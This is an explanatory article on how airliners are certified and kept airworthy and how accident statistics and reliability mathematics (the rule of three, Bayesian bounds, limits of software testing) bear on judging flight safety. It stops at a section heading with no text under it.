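# Airline accident records and continued airworthiness as evidence of safety

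## How airliners are approved, and what is learned only once they fly

An airline accident record is a count of accidents relative to the amount of flying. Continued airworthiness is the legal and technical work of keeping an approved aircraft design safe after it enters service. Accidents and lesser failures reveal flaws that nobody found before the aircraft flew, and manufacturers and regulators then correct those flaws across the fleet. This is one reason to expect next year's flights to be as safe as last year's. People who call airline flying safe rely mostly on this history. Engineers gather a great deal of evidence before a design carries its first passenger, but that evidence cannot establish that the design is safe enough against the gravest risks.

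### What a regulator approves before service

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and an airliner may not carry passengers unless its design has one. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The certificate covers only the design, meaning the drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and compulsory maintenance limits that define the type. In a 1998 review of the FAA's certification service, the National Academies distinguished the type certificate from a production certificate, which confirms that a factory can build aircraft to the approved design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that a particular aircraft matches the design and is in a safe condition to fly.

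The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the path to these approvals into seven phases. The manufacturer first presents the project and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of application, and the FAA adds special conditions for features too new for any existing rule to fit. For each rule, the manufacturer writes a plan to show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff review the plans, check that prototypes match the drawings and oversee the flight tests before a final board issues the certificate.

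The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the current online text of the US regulations, requires the manufacturer, as the applicant, to show that the design complies with every applicable rule and to sign a statement saying so. The FAA must then agree that the design complies and also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

In practice, the manufacturer's engineers also do much of the checking. *Watching the Watchmaker*, by the sociologist Downer (2009), describes how the FAA deputises experienced employees of the manufacturer to oversee tests and calculations. In 1980 there were about three such deputies for each member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were eleven. The FAA delegated practically all the certification work for the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer because its own staff did not know the system well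 enough to judge it. These figures are old, but the difficulty persists because the people who understand a complex system best are usually the people building it. A senior FAA official told a safety conference in 1990 that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety", and that responsibility ultimately rested with manufacturers and airlines.

### Who does what once the aircraft is flying

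Airlines operate and maintain the aircraft, and the FAA approves their operations and maintenance programmes separately from the design. The State of Design, the country whose regulator oversees the designer, leads work on the type's continued airworthiness. Other countries usually validate its certificate after checking the design against their own rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards that member states write into their own law, but it does not certify aircraft.

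The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. US law lists thirteen kinds of event that the manufacturer must report, including engine failures, fires caused by a faulty system and the loss of more than one hydraulic system on the same flight. According to the eCFR, it must report within 24 hours of determining that such an event has happened, and it must also report defects that could cause one. If aircraft already in service need correcting, the manufacturer must send the FAA the data for an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop flying aircraft of that type.

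In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA, investigates accidents and recommends changes. It cannot make rules, and its recommendations can take years to be acted on. In 1999 the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that future airliners have a reliably redundant system for moving the rudder. The FAA responded twenty-five years later by changing its design rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

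That rule change also shows that approval standards come partly from service experience. Until 2024, the general US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an airliner in which a latent failure, one that gives no sign when it occurs, could leave the aircraft one further failure away from a crash. Accidents, incidents and service difficulties persuaded the FAA to tighten the rules. Designers must now eliminate such latent failures as far as is practical, and otherwise keep the time one can go unnoticed as short as possible.

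Regulators approve an airliner by judging how its design will behave before it enters service. Continued airworthiness is the ongoing work of responding to what happens once it flies. According to the National Academies, in 1998 the FAA's certification service ranked this work above both rulemaking and the certification of new designs because it had the greatest immediate effect on the safety of aircraft in operation.

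### The one-in-a-billion requirement

US law sets its strictest requirements for "catastrophic" failure conditions, in which a failure or combination of failures would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Every such condition must be "extremely improbable", and none may result from a single failure. Under the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the more harm a failure condition would cause, the less likely it must be.

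| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
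| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that engineers do not expect the condition to arise even once in the combined working lives of all aircraft of the type. The number is only a rough aid to applying that definition, and the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times higher as being "on the order of" one in a billion. A low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

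The figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators there took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to faults in aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

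The limit of one failure per billion flight hours thus applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a critical system fails at exactly this rate, the chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. Their figure implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft, which gives 0.1 expected failures. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a rate ten times higher would give one expected catastrophe from that system alone, and an airliner has many such systems.

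By the same arithmetic, if all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, about ten catastrophic failures would be expected over the life of that fleet. The FAA states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals, and they would be poor ones. They also leave out much of what causes accidents. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. For errors in the design itself, including software, it relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process of setting requirements and checking the work against them. In principle, an accident record covers all these causes, because it counts every crash.

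Manufacturers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure by estimating how often individual parts fail and combining the estimates according to how the parts back each other up. If each of two parts has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing during a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But the failures are not independent if a shared design error or a single fire can disable both parts, and multiplying their separate probabilities then underestimates the risk.

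Tests before service cannot check the result. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, pointed out that a single system would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, and no test programme could practicably run enough systems side by side to reach that total. Cleverer testing cannot make up the difference, since the FAA accepts that for highly integrated systems it may be impossible even to list all the states that would need testing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if designers did achieve such reliability, nobody would know until the product had been used very extensively.

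Confirmation therefore has to come from service, and the approval system allows for this to some extent. When a system is too new for good data to exist, the FAA advises manufacturers to make the design or the analysis more cautious. They may relax that caution later, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks, once experience in service supports the change. Downer found that the service records of most modern airliners eventually confirmed the regulators' predictions. Downer's explanation is that the predictions never really depended on tests and calculations, because each new airliner differs so little from its predecessors that regulators can rely on how those performed.

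### The argument from the record

If use has to supply the proof, the case for the safety of airline flying takes roughly this form:

1. The count of accidents is complete.
2. There has been enough exposure, meaning enough flights or flight hours, to put a bound on the risk.
3. Future flights will resemble past ones.
4. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators find and correct the flaws that appear.

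Therefore, flying is about as safe as its accident record indicates.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Judging whether the record is complete requires deciding what to count and what to divide the count by. An accident is broadly an event in the operation of an aircraft that causes death, serious injury or major damage, but the bodies that keep the statistics differ on exactly which events qualify. Littlewood and Strigini noted that dangerous failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

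The amount of flying done so far, or exposure, limits how low a risk the record can rule out. A spotless record can therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the critical system in the fleet of 1,000 aircraft were ten times as likely to fail as the rules allow, the fleet would still have a better than one-in-three chance of completing its 30 years without that system failing once.

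How well past safety records predict future safety depends on the aircraft and the conditions in which people use them. Downer gives the example of the US infantry's rifles, whose reliability data became much less useful when the army went to fight in Vietnam, where the air was humid and discipline was changing. Airline accident records may also become less useful when airlines introduce a new design, fly a new kind of route or hire a new generation of pilots.

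The premise about correction leaves open whether anyone will notice a flaw before it kills, whether every operator will apply the remedy, and whether the remedy will work. Littlewood and Strigini were wary on the last point because a software repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit in principle to how much worse the new fault may be. Correction also conflicts with the assumption that the future will resemble the past, because a repair meant to make the aircraft safer than its record also makes it slightly different from the aircraft that produced the record.

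## Choosing what to count as an accident and what to divide it by

The argument from accident records starts with a complete count, and whether a count is complete depends on what it is meant to include. Anyone compiling an accident rate must first decide which events are accidents, which aircraft and operators to include, whose deaths to count, and what unit to measure flying in. For 2025, these choices determined whether the recorded number of fatal accidents rose or fell.

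The most widely quoted world figures come from ICAO and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for more than 370 airlines that account for about 85% of global air traffic. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights. ICAO counted 85 accidents on about 38 million flights.

| Compiler | Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
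| IATA | Accidents | 54 | 51 |
| IATA | Accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| IATA | Fatal accidents | 7 | 8 |
| IATA | Fatality risk per million flights | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| ICAO | Accidents | 95 | 85 |
| ICAO | Accidents per million departures | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| ICAO | Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 |
| ICAO | Deaths per billion passengers | 65 | 78 |

Chance may explain changes this small from one year to the next, but not why two organizations report different figures for the same year.

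### Which events count

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reprints ICAO's definition of an accident. The event must happen between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. Someone must also die or be seriously injured, or the aircraft must go missing or suffer damage that weakens it and would normally need major repair. Serious injuries include a broken arm and any injury that puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours.

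IATA counts an event as an accident only if it involves a death or major structural damage, so a serious injury alone does not qualify. Repairing the damage must cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower, unless the owner writes the aircraft off.

ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025) lists 25 accidents on scheduled flights in its European region. Six involved turbulence, six happened during ground handling and two were evacuations. IATA's list of 51 accidents includes none of those 14 and only six of the 25. If other regions are similar, injuries and minor ground damage explain much of the gap between IATA's 51 accidents and ICAO's 85. ICAO's count is the better guide to the chance of getting hurt on a flight, while IATA's is closer to the chance of an accident that wrecks the aircraft or kills someone.

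Inflation also lowers a dollar threshold in real terms. IATA has not adjusted its $1 million threshold since 2005, so each year slightly milder damage qualifies as an accident, and the fall in its accident rate understates the real improvement. Counting only "hull losses", aircraft that are beyond repair, does not avoid the problem. IATA stopped publishing separate rates for them in 2025, after finding that owners had sometimes scrapped an aircraft because it was not worth repairing rather than because the damage was severe.

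Some compilers also leave out accidents until their cause has been classified. On 12 June 2025 Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost engine thrust and crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the deadliest accident of the year. Boeing's summary leaves it out because ICAO's classification group had listed its cause as unknown when the summary went to press. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* leaves it out for the same reason. Including the crash would raise Boeing's count of deaths on board jets from 67 to 308 for 2025, and from 1,115 to 1,356 for the ten years to 2025.

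Boeing adds such accidents back once investigators have classified them, but that can take a long time. It only recently added EgyptAir flight 804, which crashed in 2016. The rule suits engineers tracking which kinds of accident are becoming rarer. It suits passengers less well, because an unexplained crash is just as deadly, so anyone using these totals to judge the risk of flying needs to add Air India 171. Both manufacturers also exclude sabotage and military attack, which makes sense for judging aircraft and airlines but leaves out part of the danger to the people on board.

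### Which aircraft and operators count

ICAO's headline figures cover scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes heavier than 5,700 kg. IATA uses the same weight limit but adds charter and cargo flights, while leaving out executive jets, test flights and piston aircraft.

This difference probably explains the whole gap between IATA's eight fatal accidents and ICAO's four in 2025. IATA's eight include two cargo jets: a UPS MD-11 that crashed on take-off at Louisville, Kentucky, and an ACT Airlines 747 that veered off the runway in Hong Kong. Boeing classes both as charter cargo, so a count of scheduled flights would exclude them. ICAO's four accidents killed 387 people. *How safe was air travel in 2025?*, by the journalist Calder, reports 388 deaths in the year's four fatal accidents to passenger aircraft, so these are probably the same four. The remaining two on IATA's list would then be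 small turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) on unscheduled flights.

For 2024, ICAO counted ten fatal accidents in its narrower set of flights and IATA counted only seven in its wider one, so scope does not explain the difference. The two bodies define a fatal accident in similar terms. Some of the difference may come from how each judged particular deaths, and some from IATA's 2025 revision of its criteria, which it also applied to earlier years. The opposite trends are therefore only partly explained. ICAO's fall from ten to four does not show that all commercial flying became less deadly, because its count excluded two fatal cargo crashes. IATA's rise from seven to eight is also weak evidence of a trend, since it is a difference of one accident.

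Some deaths are in neither ICAO's nor IATA's headline count. A Dassault Falcon 50 crashed in Türkiye on 23 December 2025, killing eight people. ICAO records the crash on a separate European list of non-scheduled flights, and IATA excludes executive jets.

The manufacturers count a narrower set of aircraft. Boeing counts jets above 27,216 kg but leaves out those built in China or the former Soviet Union, for lack of operating data. Airbus counts jets that carry more than 40 passengers, along with their cargo versions. Neither includes turboprops, which had four of the eight fatal accidents IATA counted in 2025 and an overall accident rate about four times that of jets. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) covers airliners of all types and lists 101 accidents, 28% fewer than in 2024.

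As a result, sources differ on how often a flight ended in a fatal accident in 2025. IATA's figures give one in 4.8 million flights, ICAO's about one in 9 million and Airbus's about one in 12 million. The Dutch consultancy To70 put it at around one in 7 million, according to Travel Tomorrow.

### Whose deaths count, and for how much

A fatal accident may kill one person or everyone on board. IATA's fatality risk takes account of this by weighting each accident by the share of the people on board who died:

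fatality risk = (sum over all accidents of deaths on board ÷ people on board) ÷ millions of flights

Air India 171 contributes 241/242, or almost 1. The UPS crash killed all three crew, so it contributes 3/3, or 1. The Hong Kong accident contributes nothing, because the four people on board survived and the two who died were in a vehicle on the ground. The size of the aircraft makes no difference. The result is the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight will die, which was about one in 6 million for 2025.

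Although the accident rate fell between 2024 and 2025, fatality risk almost tripled, mainly because fatal accidents killed a larger share of the people on board. Multiplying each year's fatality risk by its number of flights gives the equivalent number of accidents without survivors, which was about 2.3 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. There were seven fatal accidents in 2024 and eight in 2025, so on average a fatal accident killed roughly a third of the people on board in 2024 and more than four-fifths in 2025.

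IATA attributes the increase to a small number of fatal accidents, such as those of Air India 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, which lost all 64 people on board when it collided with an army helicopter near Washington. This explanation holds for deaths, since the two flights made up over 77% of the year's deaths on board, but they contribute only about 2 of the 6.6. The rest came from less publicised crashes, mostly of small or cargo aircraft with few people on board. Without the two flights, fatality risk would still have been about 0.12, twice the figure for 2024.

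Fatality risk also excludes people outside the aircraft, so people who live near an airport would need a different measure. Accidents in 2025 killed 35 people on the ground, including the 19 in Ahmedabad and 11 in Louisville. IATA has reported such deaths since 2023, but in a separate category.

### Departures, hours or passengers

Most compilers divide by departures because, according to Boeing, accidents correlate more closely with departures than with flight hours, aircraft in service or passenger miles. Danger is concentrated at the start and end of a flight. Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing take up about 6% of a ninety-minute flight, but 70% of fatal jet accidents between 2016 and 2025 happened in those phases. Cruising takes up 57% of the time, and 10% of the fatal accidents happened then.

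An extra hour at altitude adds little risk. Suppose one airline flies ten-hour routes, another flies one-hour routes, and both have the same chance of crashing on any flight. The long-haul airline's accident rate per hour would be a tenth of the other's, although its passengers run the same risk on each trip. Rates per hour can also mislead when used to compare different years, because they fall as flights grow longer, even if no flight becomes safer. The average jet flight since 1959 has lasted just under two hours, but the average in 2025 was about 2.4 hours.

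Hours are still the natural unit for faults that become more likely the longer a part runs, and the approval rules use hours. Comparing those rules with accident rates per departure requires multiplying the hourly limit by the hours per flight. At 2.4 hours per flight, a limit of one failure per billion hours is about 2.4 failures per billion departures.

The third option is to divide deaths by passenger boardings. This gives the risk to a randomly chosen passenger, so a full airliner counts for far more than a nearly empty one. ICAO's figure of 78 deaths per billion passengers is about one death per 13 million boardings, although the deaths include people killed on the ground.

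The number of deaths per billion passengers depends heavily on single crashes. Flight Safety Foundation noted that Air India 171 alone caused 67% of the deaths ICAO counted for 2025. Without that crash, the rate would have fallen to about 26 per billion, less than half the 2024 figure, instead of rising.

### The fall since 1959

Both the manufacturers' figures and IATA's show the long decline. Boeing records 645 fatal accidents on 998 million jet departures since 1959, or one for every 1.5 million. In 2025 there was one for every 11 million, or one for every 8 million with Air India 171 included. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 the rate of all accidents fell by 35% and the rate of fatal accidents by 60%, while departures rose by 22%. IATA, which includes turboprops, found a fall from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

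The choice of definition is unlikely to explain a decline this large and consistent. The cause is harder to determine. Airbus attributes much of the decline to technology and sorts jets into four generations. The table shows each generation's fatal accident rate, averaged over the latest ten years that Airbus reports for it.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
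|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation, warnings of terrain ahead | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands and can keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

The rates for the first two generations come from an earlier period. Airbus's series for the first generation stops in the early 1980s, when training, airports and air traffic control were also worse, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement since then is due to the aircraft themselves. Third- and fourth-generation aircraft both fly today, and the newer generation's rate is less than a third of the older one's. But the airlines that fly newer aircraft may differ from those that fly older ones in ways that affect safety.

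The rates also depend on how Airbus sorts aircraft into generations. It defines the fourth generation by fly-by-wire, not by age, and places every modern version of the Boeing 737 in the third, so the two fatal crashes of the recent 737 MAX count as third-generation accidents. The aircraft on Air India flight 171 was fourth-generation, but the figure of 0.04 leaves out its crash. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, their busiest year, so they cannot have made many more than 210 million in ten years. Including the crash would therefore add at least 0.005 to their rate. The ranking would not change, but Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

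The accidents that each technology was meant to prevent provide more specific evidence. The rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between the second and third generations, and fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91% between the third and fourth. General improvements in aviation would not obviously reduce these two kinds of accident more than others, so these figures support Airbus's explanation better than the overall rates do.

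### Whether a world average hides unsafe operators

The world average accident rate might fall even if some airlines remain dangerous. Airlines with more flights have more weight in the average, and those on the register of IATA's safety audit make about 80% of the flights in IATA's data. A small group of dangerous airlines would barely change the average.

Accident rates differ widely between groups of airlines. IATA reports that its member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025 and other airlines had 3.09, so the world rate of 1.32 is a poor estimate for either group. From 2021 to 2025, airlines based in Africa had 9.37 accidents per million flights, about fifty times the rate of 0.18 for airlines based in North Asia.

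The average accident rate can change even when no airline's own rate does. Non-members made about a quarter of the flights in 2025. If their share rose to 35% and every airline kept its present rate, the world rate would increase from 1.32 to about 1.55.

Defenders of the world average can reply that the compilers publish these breakdowns and that the improvement extends beyond the safest airlines. Boeing finds that the fatal accident rate has fallen over recent decades in all seven of its regions. The average also fairly describes flying as a whole, but it is misleading as evidence that a particular airline is safe. A narrower rate is better for that purpose.

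Airlines outside IATA's audit register fly mostly turboprops, so part of the gap in accident rates between members and others reflects the aircraft. For jets alone, IATA reports a 2025 rate of 0.70 for its members and 1.03 for all airlines. For turboprops the rates are 1.08 and 4.08, a much larger difference. The audit may not have caused either difference, because careful airlines may be more likely to join. In the Asia-Pacific region, members had the higher rate in 2025, at 1.08 against 0.50.

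Smaller groups also leave less flying to count, so their rates can mislead. African members of IATA had a rate of 1.60 in 2025 and other African airlines a rate of 22.62, but those figures imply just one accident among the members and six among the rest. In Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025, Western and Central Africa had by far the highest jet accident rate in the world, at 23.26 per million departures, against 0.65 in Asia and the Pacific. Its fatal accident rate was zero, the lowest of any region. Both of its rates are based on only about half a million departures.

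The count may also be less complete in such places. A fatal crash is hard to hide, but a damaged aircraft enters the record only if somebody reports it. IATA found that only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced a completed report, and in Africa the figure was 19%. An accident can be counted without a completed report, but the low figure suggests that the authorities there follow up accidents less reliably. Africa's recorded rate of non-fatal accidents, already the highest in the world, may therefore be too low.

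## Working out how low a risk the record can show

From 2016 to 2025 no jet had a fatal accident in Western and Central Africa, but the region's half a million departures in that period are too few to show that flying there is safe. A short calculation gives the number of flights without a fatal accident needed to support any claim about risk. The same mathematics shows whether a fall in the accident rate is larger than chance would produce, and why testing an aircraft before it enters service cannot replace a service record.

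### The rule of three

Suppose that every flight has the same small chance, p, of ending in an accident, and that no flight affects another. One flight then has a chance of 1 − p of ending safely, and n flights in a row have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p and large n this is almost exactly e^(−np), where e is about 2.718 and np is the average number of accidents in n flights. Events that occur independently and at a constant average rate form a Poisson process. If the average number of accidents in a period is m, the chance of exactly k accidents is

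P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ ÷ (1 × 2 × … × k)

and the chance of none is e^(−m).

A clean record counts against high values of p because they would make such a record improbable. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

This value of p is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate the record does not rule out at 95% confidence. The shortcut is called the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Supporting the same bound at 99% confidence takes a longer record, because the 3 becomes 4.6. This is why *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, requires 4,602 failure-free trials to support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000.

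A single accident raises the bound by 58%, because the 3 becomes 4.74.

| Flights | 95% upper bound with no accident | 95% upper bound with one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 210 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 21 million |

If an airline has its first accident on its millionth flight, it must make about 580,000 more flights without another before the upper bound on its accident rate falls back to its level just before the accident. As accidents accumulate, the bound moves closer to the observed rate. With ten accidents, it is 1.7 times that rate.

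For Western and Central Africa, the rule gives an upper bound of six fatal accidents per million departures. That is about nine times the average for all the jet flights Boeing has counted since 1959, so the region's perfect record is compatible with very poor safety.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues defend the use of probability in judging software against some engineers' objection that software does not wear out and always fails in the same way under the same circumstances. They argue that nobody knows in advance which circumstances will cause a failure or when they will arise, and that the probability describes this uncertainty. The model's other assumptions are more doubtful. If one hidden flaw causes several crashes, accidents come in clusters and a clean record is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The chance of an accident must also stay the same across both the period counted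 and the period predicted, a condition called stationarity.

### Whether the fall in fatal accidents is more than luck

IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate fell by more than a third, but judging whether luck could explain the fall requires the counts as well as the rates.

For the earlier period, IATA (2018) reported an average of 10.8 fatal accidents a year, or 54 in all. At one per 3.5 million flights, that implies about 189 million flights. In the same release, IATA reported 74.8 accidents of all kinds a year, at 2.01 per million flights, which implies 186 million flights, close to the first estimate. For the later period, an average of 34.5 million flights a year gives a total of 172.5 million, with about 31 fatal accidents.

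| | 2012–2016 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights (millions) | 189 | 172.5 |
| Fatal accidents | 54 | 31 |
| Fatal accidents if the 85 were shared out in proportion to flights | 44 | 41 |

If the risk per flight had not changed, each of the 85 accidents would have had a 52% chance of falling in the earlier period, because 52% of the flights did. In that case, 54 or more of the accidents would fall in the earlier period about one time in forty, so luck is an unlikely explanation but not an absurd one. The size of the improvement is much less certain than its existence. At 95% confidence, the data fit a fall in risk per flight of anything from 2% to 60%.

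The later count is uncertain. IATA's *Fact Sheet Safety* (2024) lists 7, 5 and 1 fatal accidents for 2021 to 2023. Adding the 7 and 8 reported for 2024 and 2025 gives 28, three fewer than the later count, and IATA's later revisions to its criteria and data may account for the difference. With 28 accidents, the chance that luck alone would produce so large a fall drops to about one in a hundred. Since 2023, IATA has also counted accidents that kill only people outside the aircraft. If the old figure of 54 leaves these out, the real improvement is larger than the table suggests.

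Slightly earlier figures give much stronger evidence of a decline. IATA (2016) reported a five-year average of 17.6 fatal accidents a year, and IATA (2017) reported 13.4 for 2011–2015, so the higher figure must be for 2010–2014, which makes 88 accidents in those five years. If airlines flew roughly as much then as in 2021–2025, a fall from 88 to the later period's 31 would happen by chance less than once in a million times. The long decline is therefore real, although the two periods in IATA's headline are only moderately good evidence of it.

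A single year shows very little. If six fatal accidents a year is the true average, the Poisson formula gives these chances:

| Fatal accidents in a year | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2% |
| 2 or 3 | 13% |
| 4 to 8 | 70% |
| 9 or 10 | 11% |
| 11 or more | 4% |

IATA counted 1, 7 and 8 fatal accidents in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The counts for 2024 and 2025 are ordinary, but 2023 was a very good year. A year that good would occur by chance about once in sixty years, which still gives roughly a one-in-six chance of at least one in a decade. The three years together had 16 fatal accidents, against an expected 18. Comparing only 2023 and 2024 would show a sevenfold rise in fatal accidents, even though the underlying risk might not have changed.

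The counts also provide a rough check on the model. In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts, which measures how widely they scatter, equals their average. IATA's published counts for 2019 to 2025 average 5.7 and have a variance of 6.6, so they scatter about as much as chance alone would produce. The check is only rough because the number of flights halved in 2020.

This scatter limits how quickly anyone could notice a real change. If the risk halved overnight, from an average of six fatal accidents a year to three, the next year's count would be three or fewer about 65% of the time. But it would also be that low 15% of the time if nothing had changed.

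### A billion clean hours for a billion-hour claim

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate, but a regulator or passenger may want the chance that the next stretch of operation will pass without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and adjusts them as evidence comes in. They described the initial beliefs by two numbers, a and b. These work roughly as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours, so the expected failure rate is a/b. After a further t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

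((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The clean hours simply add to b, and the larger b already is, the less difference they make.

An observer with no prior knowledge might treat every possible failure rate as equally plausible. This corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure give an even chance of surviving another thousand, so someone who wants an even chance of surviving a billion hours must first see a billion hours without failure. An even chance is a low standard for an aircraft, and for a 95% chance of survival, the next period can be only one-nineteenth as long as the failure-free record.

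Littlewood and Strigini admitted that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know a good deal about how a system was built. They therefore worked out how much prior belief would be needed to make up for a short test. In one of their examples, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and it has passed a test of a thousand. An observer with prior parameters a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 reaches even odds after the test, but must already have put the chance of surviving a million hours at 45.8% before it. The test raised that chance by only about four percentage points.

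Rejecting Bayesian methods because they rely on prior beliefs does not avoid this limit. Someone who treats all failure rates as equally plausible before seeing a clean record will afterwards put a 95% probability on a rate below 3/n, the same limit that the rule of three gives. Littlewood and Strigini found that Bayesian and non-Bayesian results generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior beliefs are extremely strong.

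Strong beliefs need their own evidence, and the obvious source is the success of earlier products built by the same methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%. Even this figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

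### Why more testing and debugging cannot close the gap

Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about what an observer may believe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long the tests would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. In life testing, engineers run copies of a system under real conditions until some fail. The expected wait for the first failure is the average time to failure divided by the number of copies.

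| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

This target is ten times stricter than the aviation rule of one failure per billion hours. Under the aviation rule, each time in the table would be a tenth as long, and 10,000 copies would need about 11 years. That is still impractical, because Butler and Finelli reckoned that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such a system. The times in the table also run only to the first failure, which gives just a rough estimate of the rate. A more precise estimate would take longer.

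Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the test would take 16 days. But flight control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't be sped up much.

Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, using statistical methods called reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six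 programs, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates favour the method because they assume that the trend holds far beyond the data. Even for a much slower system, with one input a minute and testing a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last fault would take between 19 and 66 years.

Testers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each remaining fault is harder to find, and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, its average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. They also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an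 error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Adding backup programs written by separate teams would bring only limited improvement, because such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Testing can still settle more modest claims, because they require a few thousand realistic trials, which is feasible, rather than a few billion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was licensed in the early 1990s. Its main protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review found that the plant would be safe enough with one failure in 1,000, partly because it could rely more on a simpler backup system. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

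### The chance that there is no fault at all

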